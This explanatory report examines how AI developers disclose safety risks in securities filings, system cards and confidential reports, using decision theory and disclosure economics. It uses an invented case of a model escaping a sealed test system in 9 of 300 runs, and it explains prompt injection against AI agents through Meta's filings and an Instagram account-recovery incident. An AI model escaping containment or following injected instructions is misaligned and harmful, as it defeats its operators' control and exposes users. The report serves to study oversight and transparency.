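# Decision-useful disclosure of AI safety risks to investors, regulators and the public

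## Who reads AI risk disclosures, and where the information appears

AI risk disclosure is reporting by companies that build or use artificial intelligence about what could go wrong with it. Some of the risks are commercial, such as a lawsuit over the text a company used to train a model. Others fall on people who may have no dealings with the company, for example if a model helps someone plan an attack or acts against its operators' instructions. The law requires some of this reporting, and companies volunteer the rest. They publish much of it and send part of it to government offices in confidence.

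In this report, information is decision-useful if it can change what a particular reader does and is reliable enough to act on. An omission is information relevant to a reader's decision that a document leaves out, whether or not the law required the company to include it. Both definitions depend on who is reading. For example, the failure rate of a safety test may determine which product a hospital chooses but have no bearing on a bondholder's decision.

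Banks, retailers and carmakers all have AI risks to report, but the hardest cases are frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They know things about their models that outsiders cannot easily check.

### Three audiences and their decisions

| Audience | What it decides | What it can read |
|---|---|---|
| Investors, with lenders and insurers | Whether to buy or sell, and at what price; how to vote as shareholders; whether to lend or insure, and on what terms | Public documents; the largest can also negotiate for private answers |
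| Regulators | Whether to inspect, permit or sanction; what rules to write | Public documents, confidential reports, and records they have the power to demand |
| The public | Whether to use a product, complain or sue; how to vote in elections | Public documents, mostly by way of journalists, researchers and campaign groups |

*Companies are Using AI More Than Ever*, a post by Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that works with companies and outside experts on AI practice, groups readers by the kind of report they use. Investors, lenders and other creditors are the main users of financial reports, while civil society organizations, governments and academics are the main users of sustainability reports, which cover a company's effects on people and the environment. According to the post, the two groups' interests are hard to separate, since privacy, bias and safety may matter to both.

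The overlap is limited, though, because investors have a financial reason to care about harm to other people roughly to the extent that it also hurts the company, through lost customers, lawsuits, fines or new rules. If the people harmed never learn the cause, the harm may cost the company nothing, but regulators and the public still have good reason to want to know about it.

### The documents

Three of the main documents are securities filings, which companies make with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US agency that oversees the sale and trading of shares. The first is the annual report (Form 10-K) of a US-listed company. Managers and lawyers write it, the chief executive and finance chief certify it, and anyone can read it for free. It includes risk factors, which are passages that warn investors about what could harm the company. The company and its executives can be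 liable to investors for misleading statements in the report, but investors who sue for fraud must generally prove that someone knew a statement was misleading or was reckless about whether it was.

A current report (Form 8-K) is shorter and comes out faster, but the same people write it and can read it, and much the same liability applies. A listed company usually files one within four business days of a specified important event, such as a bankruptcy, a change of auditor or a serious cybersecurity incident. A failed AI safety test is not a specified event, so a company would file a report about one only if the failure led to a specified event or if the company chose to.

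The prospectus matters most for companies about to sell shares to the public for the first time. It is the main part of Form S-1, which the company writes with its bankers and lawyers. Jia, a law student, explains in *The LLM Public Offering*, a post from early 2026, that the prospectus must include everything the form specifically requires, plus any other material information needed to keep the rest from misleading readers. A rule called Item 105 also requires a section on risk factors. The prospectus carries the strictest liability of any document in this field. The company is liable to buyers for a material error even if nobody there knew of it, and directors and banks share that liability unless they can show that they investigated with reasonable care.

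Jia points out that none of these rules was written with AI in mind. Safety information therefore appears in the filings only if it meets general tests of what matters to an investor. Jia expected a frontier developer's prospectus to reveal mostly commercial information: accumulated losses, contracts with cloud and chip suppliers, and liabilities over training data.

Developers put most of the technical detail elsewhere, in three kinds of document that they write themselves. A system card is a developer's public account of a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards, usually issued at release. A risk report is a periodic assessment of the catastrophic risks from the developer's models and practices, and it can cover models that only the company's own staff use. Anyone can read the published version of either, though a developer may give outside reviewers a fuller text of a risk report. A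 safety framework, also public, is a standing policy that sets out which capabilities the developer would regard as dangerous, how it will test for them and what it will do if it finds them. Readers can use the framework as a checklist, and can at least see when a system card has no result for a test the developer promised.

Liability for errors in these three is much patchier. General laws against deceptive business practices apply to them, and California's 2025 law on frontier developers forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Securities law can also apply, because its ban on fraud covers any public statement that misleads investors, not only formal filings. This ban has little practical force while a company is private. Once the company's shares trade on an exchange, thousands of buyers can sue together over a misleading system card if they can show that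 it affected the price.

Some reports go confidentially to an authority and are never published. The developer answers to that authority for errors, under whatever law required the report. Californian and European rules on serious AI incidents work partly in this way. Investors and users can hardly sue over the contents of a report they have not seen, because they cannot have relied on it. A prospectus can also start out confidential, in which case the regulator reads and comments on drafts before investors see any of it. Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1 to the SEC, and that it would have the option to go public once the SEC finished its review.

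Public incident databases record AI incidents, which are events in which an AI system directly or indirectly caused harm. Researchers and volunteers usually compile the entries from news stories and submissions, and anyone can consult them. An editor who publishes a false accusation might face a defamation claim, but nobody is liable to readers for a missing incident. The databases can cover only what reporters, victims and employees have brought to light.

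Partnership on AI reviewed the formal reports of 50 of the world's largest companies, half of them technology firms, and found that where they disclosed information about AI varied widely. Companies often put broad business risks in SEC filings and broad policy statements in sustainability reports, and some added detail in a separate AI report. The group left open whether test results for particular models belong in mainstream company reports. An investor who reads only the annual report may therefore miss test results that a diligent customer finds in a system card.

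### Which developers have public shareholders

Which of these documents exist for a developer depends on whether its shares are listed. Alphabet (the parent of Google), Microsoft, Meta and Amazon have filed annual reports with the SEC for many years, and these reports cover AI alongside advertising, retail or office software. Two more developers went public in 2026. Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, which had recently merged with his AI developer xAI, raised $75 billion in its initial public offering in June (Ruwitch, 2026, *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO*). Anthropic followed on November 19, raising $81.3 billion in the largest initial public offering in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

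Jia had expected Anthropic or OpenAI to be the first frontier developer fully subject to SEC disclosure rules, but SpaceX was first. Anthropic is the more informative case because nearly all of its business is AI models, so it cannot treat AI risk as a side issue in its filings. Neither SpaceX nor Anthropic has completed a full financial year as a listed company, so the prospectus is currently the fullest securities document on each.

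OpenAI remains private. It confidentially filed preliminary IPO paperwork with the SEC in June (ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*), but in September its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a listing in 2026. He says the IPO window has been pushed to 2027 (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). Referring to work on safety and alignment and on cooperation with governments, Altman said he was "happy to be able to do that as a private company" (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026, *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*). The delay may well help with that work, but it also leaves outsiders without a prospectus or annual report from OpenAI. They must rely on its system cards, its framework and whatever Microsoft, a large shareholder, discloses in its own filings.

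The Chinese developers are similarly split. Z.ai is already listed and had a market value of $66 billion in September, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026). The same article reports that Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, has applied confidentially to list in Hong Kong. Kitson (2026), in *Moonshot AI reaches valuation of $50 billion and targets IPO*, puts the planned listing in the first quarter of 2027. DeepSeek is still private. It completed a $15 billion funding round in October and may list in Shanghai, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026). Companies that list in Hong Kong or Shanghai publish prospectuses and annual reports under local rules, not the SEC's.

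Private companies do not have to publish the reports required of public companies, but they may not lie to their investors, because the ban on securities fraud also covers private share sales. A fund that invests a billion dollars in a private developer can ask about failed safety tests and read the answer under a confidentiality agreement, an option that customers and journalists do not have.

### Five ways information can be missing

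Even when the right document exists, it can lack the fact a reader needs, and it can do so in several ways. Take an invented developer called Larch. Larch hires a contractor to test whether a new model will stay inside a sealed computer system while it works on a task. In 9 of 300 runs the model finds a way out and connects to an outside machine. Larch's own standard allows no escapes, so the model has failed. Larch then releases the model with a system card, and the failure could be missing from the card in any of these forms:

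1. Larch does not know. The contractor filed the results away and never sent them. The card covers other tests and has nothing on containment.
2. Larch knows and stays silent. Its safety team has read the results. The card covers the same other tests and has nothing on containment.
3. Larch removes the text and admits it. Under the heading "Containment" there is only a notice that Larch has withheld the passage for security reasons.
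4. Larch gives a vague version. The card has one sentence: "In rare cases the model behaved unexpectedly during testing, and we have strengthened our safeguards."
5. Larch tells an authority and not the public. A government office receives the full results in confidence. The public card has nothing on containment.

In the first two cases the card is the same, word for word, so readers can't tell them apart. The only difference is in Larch's inbox. If an ignorant company and a concealing one would both be certain to publish this card, it is not evidence for either explanation. A reader who thought ignorance four times as likely as concealment before reading the card should think the same afterwards. Only evidence from outside the card can change those odds, such as the contractor's invoice, an employee's account, or emails obtained by an inspector with the power to demand them. A commitment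 in a safety framework to run a containment test would help a little, because the reader would then know that a result should exist, but it would not show whether Larch skipped the test, lost the result or hid it.

The fifth case looks the same as the first two to an ordinary reader, but the official who holds the confidential report is missing nothing. In the third case, Larch redacts the passage, meaning that it removes the text before publication, and includes a notice saying so. Readers know from the notice what subject to ask about. Without it, the public would be in the same position as in the second case. The vague sentence is arguably the most awkward of the five cases. It is true and gives the impression that Larch has dealt with the subject, but readers cannot learn from it that the model escaped, how often it did so, or that it failed Larch's own standard.

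These differences matter because fixing one kind of gap can make another worse. A penalty for concealing test results does not affect a company that has none, and it may even discourage testing, since a developer that skips the containment test has no failure to hide. Strict liability for a prospectus weakens that incentive because ignorance does not excuse the company, but no such rule covers system cards in general.

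## What lets a risk statement change a decision

The term "decision-useful" comes from accounting, where standard-setters chose what belongs in a company's financial reports by asking what would help an investor or lender make a decision. In the United States, the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) sets these standards, and its *Conceptual Framework for Financial Reporting* (2018) lists the qualities that make financial information useful. Many other countries follow the International Accounting Standards Board. Hong Kong's accounting institute, HKICPA, adopted the international board's text as its own *Conceptual Framework for Financial Reporting* (2022), which lists almost the same qualities as the American framework.

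### The accountants' tests

Information must be relevant and faithfully represented to be useful. Relevant information can change a decision, either because it helps the reader predict something or because it confirms or corrects an earlier judgment. Much of it does both. For example, this year's revenue helps an investor predict next year's and shows whether last year's forecast was accurate. A safety equivalent is the rate at which a model escapes from a sealed test system. Customers can use this rate to predict how the model might behave with real access, and to check the developer's claim from last year that new safeguards would work.

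Faithful representation means that a description matches the thing it describes. A perfect description would be complete, neutral and free from error, and all three can be applied to Larch, the invented developer whose model escaped in 9 of 300 runs:

- **Complete:** readers get everything they need to understand the result. Larch would have to explain what counted as an escape, which tools the model had and what its own standard was.
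- **Neutral:** the company does not slant the result to please or alarm anyone. Larch would fail if it put the 291 contained runs in the summary and the 9 escapes in an appendix.
- **Free from error:** this is weaker than it sounds. An estimate can turn out wrong and still qualify, as long as the company calls it an estimate, explains its limits and makes no mistakes in choosing and applying the method.

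A faithful account of something irrelevant doesn't help readers make a decision. FASB gives the example of a company that receives property through a government grant and accurately reports that the property cost nothing. An AI model's mathematics score, even if accurate, would be similarly unhelpful in a chapter on containment.

Four more qualities make relevant and faithful information more useful.

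| Quality | Meaning in accounting | AI safety equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Comparability | Readers can see real similarities and differences between companies, or between one company's reports over time | Two developers run the same escape test with the same tools and the same number of attempts |
| Verifiability | Knowledgeable, independent people could agree that the description is faithful | Outside testers repeat the test, or recalculate the escape rate from the logs |
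| Timeliness | The information arrives while it can still influence the decision | The developer publishes the result before customers start to rely on the model |
| Understandability | The text is clear and concise enough for a diligent reader with a reasonable knowledge of business | A hospital's technology manager can tell what the model did without reading research code |

Comparability and understandability are easy to get wrong. Figures in a uniform format are comparable only if they measure the same thing. If two developers define an escape differently, a shared table of percentages hides that difference. A company can always make a report easier to understand by leaving out the complicated parts, but the report is then incomplete and may mislead.

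A study of AI-written risk factors suggests that making risk statements easier to read does not help investors if the statements say less about the company. *When AI writes risk*, an article from the Spanish business school Esade, describes an analysis of more than 5 million sentences from US companies' risk disclosures between 2019 and 2024. AI-generated sentences rose by 38% after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Risk sections with more of these sentences were shorter and easier to read, but also more repetitive and less specific to the company. Investors traded less on them, and prices moved less and more slowly in the minutes after release. Companies with little new to report may also be the most likely to use AI for drafting, which would produce the same pattern, but even then the easier text did not give investors more to act on.

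### Putting a value on a signal

The accountants' list helps a company write a better statement, but it does not show how much a statement is worth to a reader. Decision theory has a standard formula for this. The value of information is the expected result of the best action after seeing a signal, minus the expected result of the best action without it:

V = E_s[ max_a E(u | a, s) ] − max_a E(u | a)

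Here *a* is an action, *s* is the signal, *u* is how well things turn out, and E_s is an average over all possible signals. If the reader would take the same action whatever the signal, the two terms are equal and the information has no value.

Suppose a regulator has to decide whether a developer may release a model, and thinks there is a 10% chance that the model is unsafe. Releasing an unsafe model causes a loss of 100, in whatever unit the regulator uses, and releasing a safe one causes no loss. Delaying causes a loss of 5 and gives the developer time to fix any problem. With no further information, release has an expected loss of 10 (10% of 100), so the regulator delays and accepts the loss of 5.

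Now suppose the developer publishes a warning that the model "may be unsafe". If it would publish the same warning about any model, safe or not, the regulator learns nothing. The chance stays at 10% and the regulator still delays, so the warning is worth 0.

A test is different because its result depends on the model. Say it catches 90% of unsafe models and raises a false alarm on 10% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 models like this one, 100 are unsafe and 900 are safe. The test flags 90 from each group and clears the other 820, of which 10 are unsafe.

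| Test result | How often | Chance that the model is unsafe | Best action | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 18% | 50% | Delay | 5 |
| All clear | 82% | 1.2% | Release | 1.2 |

The average loss is 18% of 5 plus 82% of 1.2, or about 1.9. Without the test it was 5, so the test is worth about 3.1.

All of that value comes from the all-clear, because the regulator was already going to delay and an alarm wouldn't change that. If the regulator had instead put the chance at 1%, it would have allowed the model's release by default, and only an alarm could have changed its decision.

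The quality of the test matters just as much. Suppose it catches only 50% of unsafe models, with the same rate of false alarms. After an all-clear, the chance that the model is unsafe is still 5.8%, so release would bring an average loss of 5.8 and the regulator should delay. The regulator should also delay after an alarm, so the test can't change the decision and is worth nothing. A developer could truthfully write "the model passed our safety test" with either test, but the statement would be worth up to 3.1 with the better test and 0 with the weaker one. Readers can't tell which applies unless they know the detection rate.

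### What a useful statement contains

This calculation shows most of what a risk statement needs to include. The statement has to identify the system it concerns, because a decision is always about something specific, such as a model, a product or a company's shares. It also has to give the severity, which is the 100 in the calculation, and the likelihood, which is the 10%.

The regulator should delay the release if the probability that it is unsafe is above 5%, which is the cost of delay divided by the cost of an unsafe release. A company cannot know every reader's threshold, but it can give the figures readers need to work out their own. It can also publish the level of risk at which it would act itself, for example by withdrawing the product.

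If a company describes what it tested and how, readers can judge the test's detection and false-alarm rates. The remaining uncertainty is the 1.2% probability left after a good result. Even a perfect score leaves some uncertainty. As a rule of thumb, if nothing goes wrong in *n* independent trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (with 95% confidence). If Larch's model had stayed contained in all 300 runs, it could still escape as often as about once in 100 runs.

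The calculation applies to a single moment, so a statement also needs a trend and a date. A 3% chance is below the regulator's threshold, but if it has been doubling every quarter, it will be above the threshold in three months. That matters for a decision that takes a year to reverse. The date shows which version of the model the developer tested and how much could have changed since.

### Meta's warning about AI agents

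Meta warned of "prompt injection, errors, and other issues related to AI agents" under the heading of security in its annual report of January 29, 2026. AI agents are systems that take actions, such as sending email or changing account settings, instead of only answering questions. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in text that an agent will read, such as an email, so that the agent follows the attacker instead of its user.

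*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) reprints the passage next to the version in Meta's next quarterly report, filed on April 30. In the later version, Meta changed "may introduce additional risks" to "have introduced additional risks" and added that users of AI agents were exposed as well as the company. The paper still classes the revision as unspecific.

Meta gave more detail in a June 5 letter to the attorney general of Nebraska, published as *Incident Notification* (2026), about attackers who had taken over Instagram accounts through an AI-assisted support tool. The tool helped people who were locked out of their accounts, but a bug in separate code meant it would send a password-reset link to an email address that did not belong to the account holder. The table compares the letter with the January warning about agents.

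| Element | January risk factor | June letter |
|---|---|---|
| System concerned | AI models, tools and applications in general | The AI-assisted account-recovery tool for Instagram |
| Severity | Compromise of source code, model weights and other assets, with no scale | Possible access to messages, contact details, birth dates and posts |
| Likelihood | None | None for the future; up to 37 accounts already affected in Nebraska |
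| Trend | "Increased" risks, with no baseline | None |
| Trigger for action | None | Meta will fix the email check before relaunching the tool |
| What Meta tested, and how | None | The cause of the failure, but no test results |
| Remaining uncertainty | Risks "not fully mitigated" | Meta does not know what the attackers read, and 37 is an upper bound |
| Date | Date of the filing | Discovery on May 31; letter on June 5 |

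The comparison is a little unfair, since it is easier to be exact about something that has already happened. Meta also could not have described this incident in January. It announced the support tool only in March, when it said the system could help prevent account takeovers, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta AI product marketed as boosting support and safety* (2026).

Allmendinger and colleagues also fault Meta for revising the passage in April without acknowledging that the risk had materialized. The official dates don't support that criticism. According to the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026), the breach began on April 17, but Meta didn't discover it until May 31, a month after it filed the revised passage.

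The January warning could still have been better, because a company can describe a type of failure before it happens. Three months earlier, Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) had explained the danger of prompt injection to engineers using an imaginary assistant that reads a user's inbox and sends replies. Vague wording is normal in this kind of document. Partnership on AI's *Disclosure of AI-related impacts, risks, and opportunities* lists quantitative metrics as absent from the formal reports it reviewed.

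Here is how a usable version might have read. Everything in it about the agent, the tests and Meta's plans is invented, and a dagger marks each invented figure and date. The revenue is the actual 2025 figure of $200,966 million reported by Meta (2026).

> As of January 15, 2026†, we are testing an AI agent that helps people locked out of Instagram recover their accounts. It can send password-reset links without human approval. An attacker who deceives it could take over another person's account, read private messages and post under that person's name. We estimate a 10% to 30%† chance of at least one successful campaign of this kind in 2026. A campaign could reach 5,000 to 200,000† accounts before we stopped it and cost us $10 million to $400 million†, or at most about 0.2% of our 2025 revenue of $201 billion. In December 2025†, outside testers made 2,000† attempts to take over test accounts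 by deceiving the agent, and 14† succeeded (0.7%). In September 2025†, 60† of 2,000† attempts succeeded (3%). The testers had two weeks† for each round and did not examine the older software that sends the reset links. Real attackers will have longer and may find other methods. We will not launch the agent if more than 2%† of attempts succeed in the final round. After launch, we will switch it off if attackers take over more than 100† accounts in a week.

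This version is several times as long as the original sentence on AI agents, so Meta could not sensibly treat every risk in its annual report this way. Under both accounting frameworks, the benefits of reporting have to justify the costs. A company might reserve this much detail for its few most serious AI risks.

Hindsight partly shaped the sentence about the older software, since the real bug was roughly there. Meta would also have more reason to keep this sentence out of a public filing than any other, because attackers could use it to decide where to look.

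### Where readers' needs conflict

Investors mostly want the exposure in money, because they have to weigh it against everything else that affects the share price. In the invented passage, that exposure is "at most about 0.2%" of revenue, and many investors would stop reading there. The real incident probably mattered even less to them financially. It affected 20,225 people, according to the Office of the Maine Attorney General. Even at an illustrative $1,000 per case, it would have cost Meta about $20 million, or 0.01% of a year's revenue. A report that gave only the exposure in money could reasonably leave the incident out.

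A regulator needs the logs of all 2,000 attempts so that its staff can recalculate the success rate, check what the testers counted as a takeover and look for methods the company missed. Investors have little use for the logs, and publishing them would show attackers which methods worked.

Members of the public would be better served by a plain comparison of whether an account is safer with this company or a rival, and with the feature on or off. In the Instagram case, the most useful fact for users was that attackers could log in only to accounts without two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. A user could act on that fact in a minute, though an investor could do almost nothing with it. Meta included it in its letter and planned to recommend the setting to affected users.

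The accounting frameworks don't resolve this conflict. HKICPA says that financial reports are not primarily meant for regulators or the public, and accepts that even the needs of investors and lenders can conflict.

Readers can differ in which test result would change their decision. In the earlier example of a model with a 10% chance of being unsafe, suppose that the company's shareholders would bear only 20 of the 100 in harm but would still lose 5 from a delay. Release then has an expected loss of 2 for them, so they would release the model by default. An alarm from the test would change their decision, whereas the regulator, who would delay by default, needs a credible all-clear. The test is worth 0.9 to the shareholders and 3.1 to the regulator. A company that reports only the results that matter to its shareholders could therefore leave out the evidence that the regulator could use.

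### Numbers for rare catastrophes

The calculation above assumes that somebody can supply the 10% figure. That is plausible for account takeovers, because companies have seen many of them. Companies have no similar experience with an AI system that helps someone build a biological weapon, or one that escapes its developer's control and causes a disaster.

Critics of precise figures argue that a statement such as "a 0.3% chance per year" would be falsely precise. It looks like a measurement but rests on the judgment of a few people, often the developer's own staff, and slightly different assumptions might have produced 0.01% or 5%. An error would also take a long time to detect, because a year without a catastrophe is likely at any of those rates. A company can choose assumptions that produce a reassuring figure, and readers may trust the figure because it looks precise.

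This serious objection has some support in the US accounting framework. FASB says that an estimate with a sufficiently large uncertainty "will not be particularly useful", even if the company has described it faithfully, although it may still be the best information available. The international text is more permissive. HKICPA says that a highly uncertain estimate may be the most useful information there is, if the company explains the uncertainty. Otherwise the company can report something slightly less relevant but easier to measure reliably, and in a few cases it should give no estimate.

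The main reply is that a decision seldom needs an exact figure. The regulator in the example only needs to know which side of 5% the chance is on. A range of 0.5% to 3% supports release and a range of 8% to 30% supports delay, wherever in the range the true chance lies. A range of 2% to 20% doesn't settle the decision, but it shows that a better test could be worth paying for. According to both frameworks, outsiders can also verify a range and its probabilities, so a company doesn't need to invent a single number to have its work checked.

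For the worst risks, though, the probability range may be too wide to help. The regulator's threshold also depends on severity. If the loss from an unsafe release could be anywhere from 100 to 10,000, the threshold could be anywhere from 5% down to 0.05%. A probability range that covers several orders of magnitude will probably include all of these possible thresholds.

Trigger points are more promising here because they replace the chance of catastrophe with something a developer can measure. Larch could commit in advance not to release a model that escapes in more than 1 of 1,000 runs. Readers would not have to agree on how likely an escape is to end in disaster to see that 9 escapes in 300 runs is too many. They could also see that 300 runs without an escape would be too few, because by the 3/*n* rule Larch would need about 3,000 to show that it had met this standard.

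A trigger still leaves some guesswork, since someone has to justify setting the limit at 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 100,000. It also works only for dangers that show up in a test before they cause harm. A company that has already seen its test results can set the limit just above them, so readers need to know whether it chose the limit before or after it ran the test.

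## Why readers do not treat silence as bad news

If Larch leaves its failed containment test out of the system card, readers could assume the worst, which in theory would make hiding the result pointless. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 that readers' suspicion of silence can force every company except the worst to publish what it knows. This result, called unraveling, depends on three conditions: readers know that the information exists, companies can publish it for free in a form that others can check, and readers are fully skeptical. AI safety information seldom meets all three.

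### How silence unravels

Suppose five developers run the same safety test and score 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10 out of 100. Customers know the five scores but not which developer got which. They pay more for a model they believe is safer. Publishing a score costs nothing, and nobody can publish a false one.

1. If all five developers stay silent, customers value each model at the average score, 50. The developers with 90 and 70 would do better by publishing, so they publish.
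2. The silent developers now have 50, 30 and 10, and customers value them at the new average, 30. The developer with 50 publishes.
3. The average of the last two is 20, so the developer with 30 publishes.
4. Only the developer with 10 is left. Customers know its score whether or not it publishes.

The same thing happens with any number of companies. Kevin Smith of Stanford gives a short proof in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*. Suppose readers value a silent company at *v*. Every company worth more than *v* will publish, so the silent ones are worth *v* or less, and their average must be below *v*. Readers have therefore valued silent companies too highly, and this is true for any *v* above the lowest possible quality.

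Unraveling also works on vague statements. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller whose boxes hold up to 100 apples. If the seller promises "at least six", a rational buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. A reader this skeptical would take Larch's sentence about "rare cases" of unexpected behavior to mean the most frequent and most serious behavior that those words could honestly cover.

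Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, calls treating silence as bad news "extreme skepticism." It requires the buyer to be able to detect that the seller is withholding something, and so, in effect, to check the statement "I have reported everything I know." Milgrom suggested that a more realistic model might leave the buyer unsure how many pieces of data the seller has, but did not explore it.

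The paper also considers a buyer who can take in only a few results. The seller reports the best ones, and the buyer assumes that the others are no better than the worst one reported. Suppose Larch ran 20 tests and its system card has room for five. Readers can make that assumption about the other 15 only if they know Larch ran them. Otherwise, they can't tell whether the five results are the best of 20 or the only ones.

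### When readers do not know that a result exists

*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) examines why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without changing the company's future earnings. In the model that Smith and other economists now teach, a manager has the information only some of the time, and a manager who has none can't prove it. Readers would then be wrong to assume that silence always means the worst possible news. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* explains that some sellers may be silent because they have nothing to disclose, and sellers with sufficiently bad news can hide among them.

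A simple model shows how much companies can hide by staying silent. In the model, company quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and each company has probability *p* of being informed, meaning that it knows its own quality. Readers know *p*, but not which companies are informed. They value every silent company at *v*, the average quality of all silent companies. An informed company publishes only if its quality is above *v*, and otherwise stays silent.

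The silent group is a mixture. Uninformed companies make up a share 1 − *p* of all companies, and their average quality is 1/2. Informed companies below the cutoff make up a share *pv*, and their average quality is *v*/2. The average for the whole group is therefore:

v = [ (1 − p) × 1/2 + pv × v/2 ] / [ (1 − p) + pv ]

Multiplying out gives a quadratic equation, pv² + 2(1 − p)v − (1 − p) = 0, whose positive solution is:

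v = √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p))

If half of companies are informed, the square root of the uninformed share is about 0.71, so the cutoff is 0.71/1.71, or about 0.41. If 90% are informed, the square root is about 0.32 and the cutoff is 0.32/1.32, or about 0.24.

| Probability that a company is informed | Cutoff | Share of all companies that stay silent | Share of silent companies that are hiding a result |
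|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.49 | 95% | 5% |
| 50% | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

Everyone in this model is rational, and readers value the silent companies correctly on average. When *p* is 50%, they value every silent company at 0.41. This overvalues the companies that are hiding a result, whose average quality is 0.21, and undervalues the uninformed companies, whose average quality is 0.5.

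Safety tests that outsiders have never heard of belong near the top of the table. If only one developer in ten runs a containment test like Larch's, Larch can hide almost any below-average result. Readers would be right to give it the benefit of the doubt, because 95% of silent developers have no result to hide. If Larch publicly commits to running the test, it moves down the table, because readers then expect a result.

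In the bottom row, where 99% of companies are informed, the worst 9% of results still stay hidden. That might be good enough for a used-car buyer, but in AI safety, regulators most need to see the worst results.

Even when everyone knows about a test, silence about it may not mean a bad result, because the test may have been inconclusive. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives an example in which a seller's test is occasionally inconclusive. The seller announces high quality but stays silent about low quality, so buyers who hear nothing can't tell a bad result from an inconclusive one. Larch could benefit from the same doubt if containment tests often crashed halfway through.

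One encouraging implication of the model is that a company free to hide a bad result gains from running the test, because it can publish a good result and is no worse off with a bad one. Penalties for concealment, by contrast, may discourage testing. The drawback of allowing concealment is that readers see a flattering selection of the results.

### When publishing is costly or nobody can check

In a 1983 model by the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia, which Smith also sets out, every company is informed and readers know it, but publishing costs a fixed amount *c*. A company now publishes only if its quality is above a new cutoff, *T* = *v* + *c*. If quality is again spread evenly from 0 to 1, the silent companies lie between 0 and *T*, so their average quality is *T*/2. Substituting this for *v* gives *T* = *T*/2 + *c*, or *T* = 2*c*.

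If publishing costs 0.1, the worst 20% of companies stay silent and readers value them at 0.1. Silence is still bad news, but readers can't tell the poor companies from the terrible ones. Once the cost reaches 0.5, no company publishes, because even one of perfect quality would raise its valuation above the average by at most 0.5, which is no more than the cost.

According to *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson, 2001), later work by Verrecchia found that the disclosure cutoff falls as information becomes more precise, because withholding precise information hurts the company more. A developer would therefore find it easier to keep quiet about a rough test than about a precise one.

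When AI developers publish safety results, the possible harms include help for attackers, hints for competitors and bad headlines. Smith notes a common criticism of the model, that the harm from publishing should depend on how good or bad the company's news is. That seems right for safety results, since the worse an unfixed weakness is, the more dangerous it is to describe. Outsiders also can't observe how harmful publishing would be, so a developer that withholds a result to protect the public and one that withholds it out of embarrassment can both cite security.

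Unraveling can also fail at the first step if readers can't check what a company publishes. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who claims to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world", which is too vague to test. So is an AI developer's claim that "Our safeguards are robust". A careless developer can publish that sentence as easily as a careful developer can, so the careful developer gains nothing from it and other developers feel no pressure to follow.

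Grossman's solution for claims that buyers can't check is a warranty. Buyers may be unable to judge a car's build quality, but they can see whether it breaks down, and they have reason to suspect a seller who won't fully cover breakdowns. An AI developer could similarly promise to compensate users whose accounts attackers take over through its product. Warranties wouldn't work for catastrophes, because a company can't credibly promise to pay for more damage than it is worth.

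### How people read silence in practice

The models above assume that readers reason perfectly. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this assumption in a laboratory game. A sender with private information chose whether to reveal it to a receiver, who then had to act. The researchers also asked both players what they believed.

Senders revealed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. Many receivers were not skeptical enough about what this silence meant, though they acted in line with their stated beliefs. Senders took advantage of this. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average.

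The film industry provides evidence from outside the laboratory. Studios normally show a film to critics before its release, but they sometimes withhold it to prevent early reviews. *Estimating Structural Models of Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchy Thinking in the Field* (Brown, Camerer and Lovallo, 2013) covers all 1,414 films that opened in more than 600 US theaters between 2000 and 2009. Studios withheld 163 of them, or about 12%, from critics. Critics eventually rated these films about 32 percentile points lower, on average, than the others.

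If moviegoers had drawn the right conclusion from missing reviews, a film withheld from critics should have earned about as much as a reviewed film of the same quality. Brown and colleagues compared revenues after adjusting for critics' and users' ratings, budget, advertising, number of theaters, genre and other factors. Withheld films earned about 6% more on their opening weekend than similar reviewed films in 2000–2005, a difference that could easily be chance, and about 35% more in 2006–2009. Studios withheld 6% of films in the earlier period and 18% in the later one.

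Brown and colleagues warn that these figures do not prove that withholding a film from critics increases its revenue, since studios choose which films to withhold and may pick those that reviews would hurt most. For example, horror and suspense films were overrepresented, and their fans may care less about reviews. This selection explains fan ratings less easily. *To Review or Not to Review?* (Brown, Camerer and Lovallo, 2012), a companion study of 1,303 films, found a pattern of disappointment among people who had seen withheld films, as if they had expected something better.

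Brown and colleagues explain this with a model in which people follow the unraveling argument for only a few steps. In the example of the five developers, a customer who takes no steps values silence at 50, and one who takes one step values it at 30. Very few people would reach 10. The researchers estimate that moviegoers reasoned about as far as participants in laboratory games do, and that studios reasoned much further. Brown and colleagues suggest that studios may have been learning over the decade to exploit the difference.

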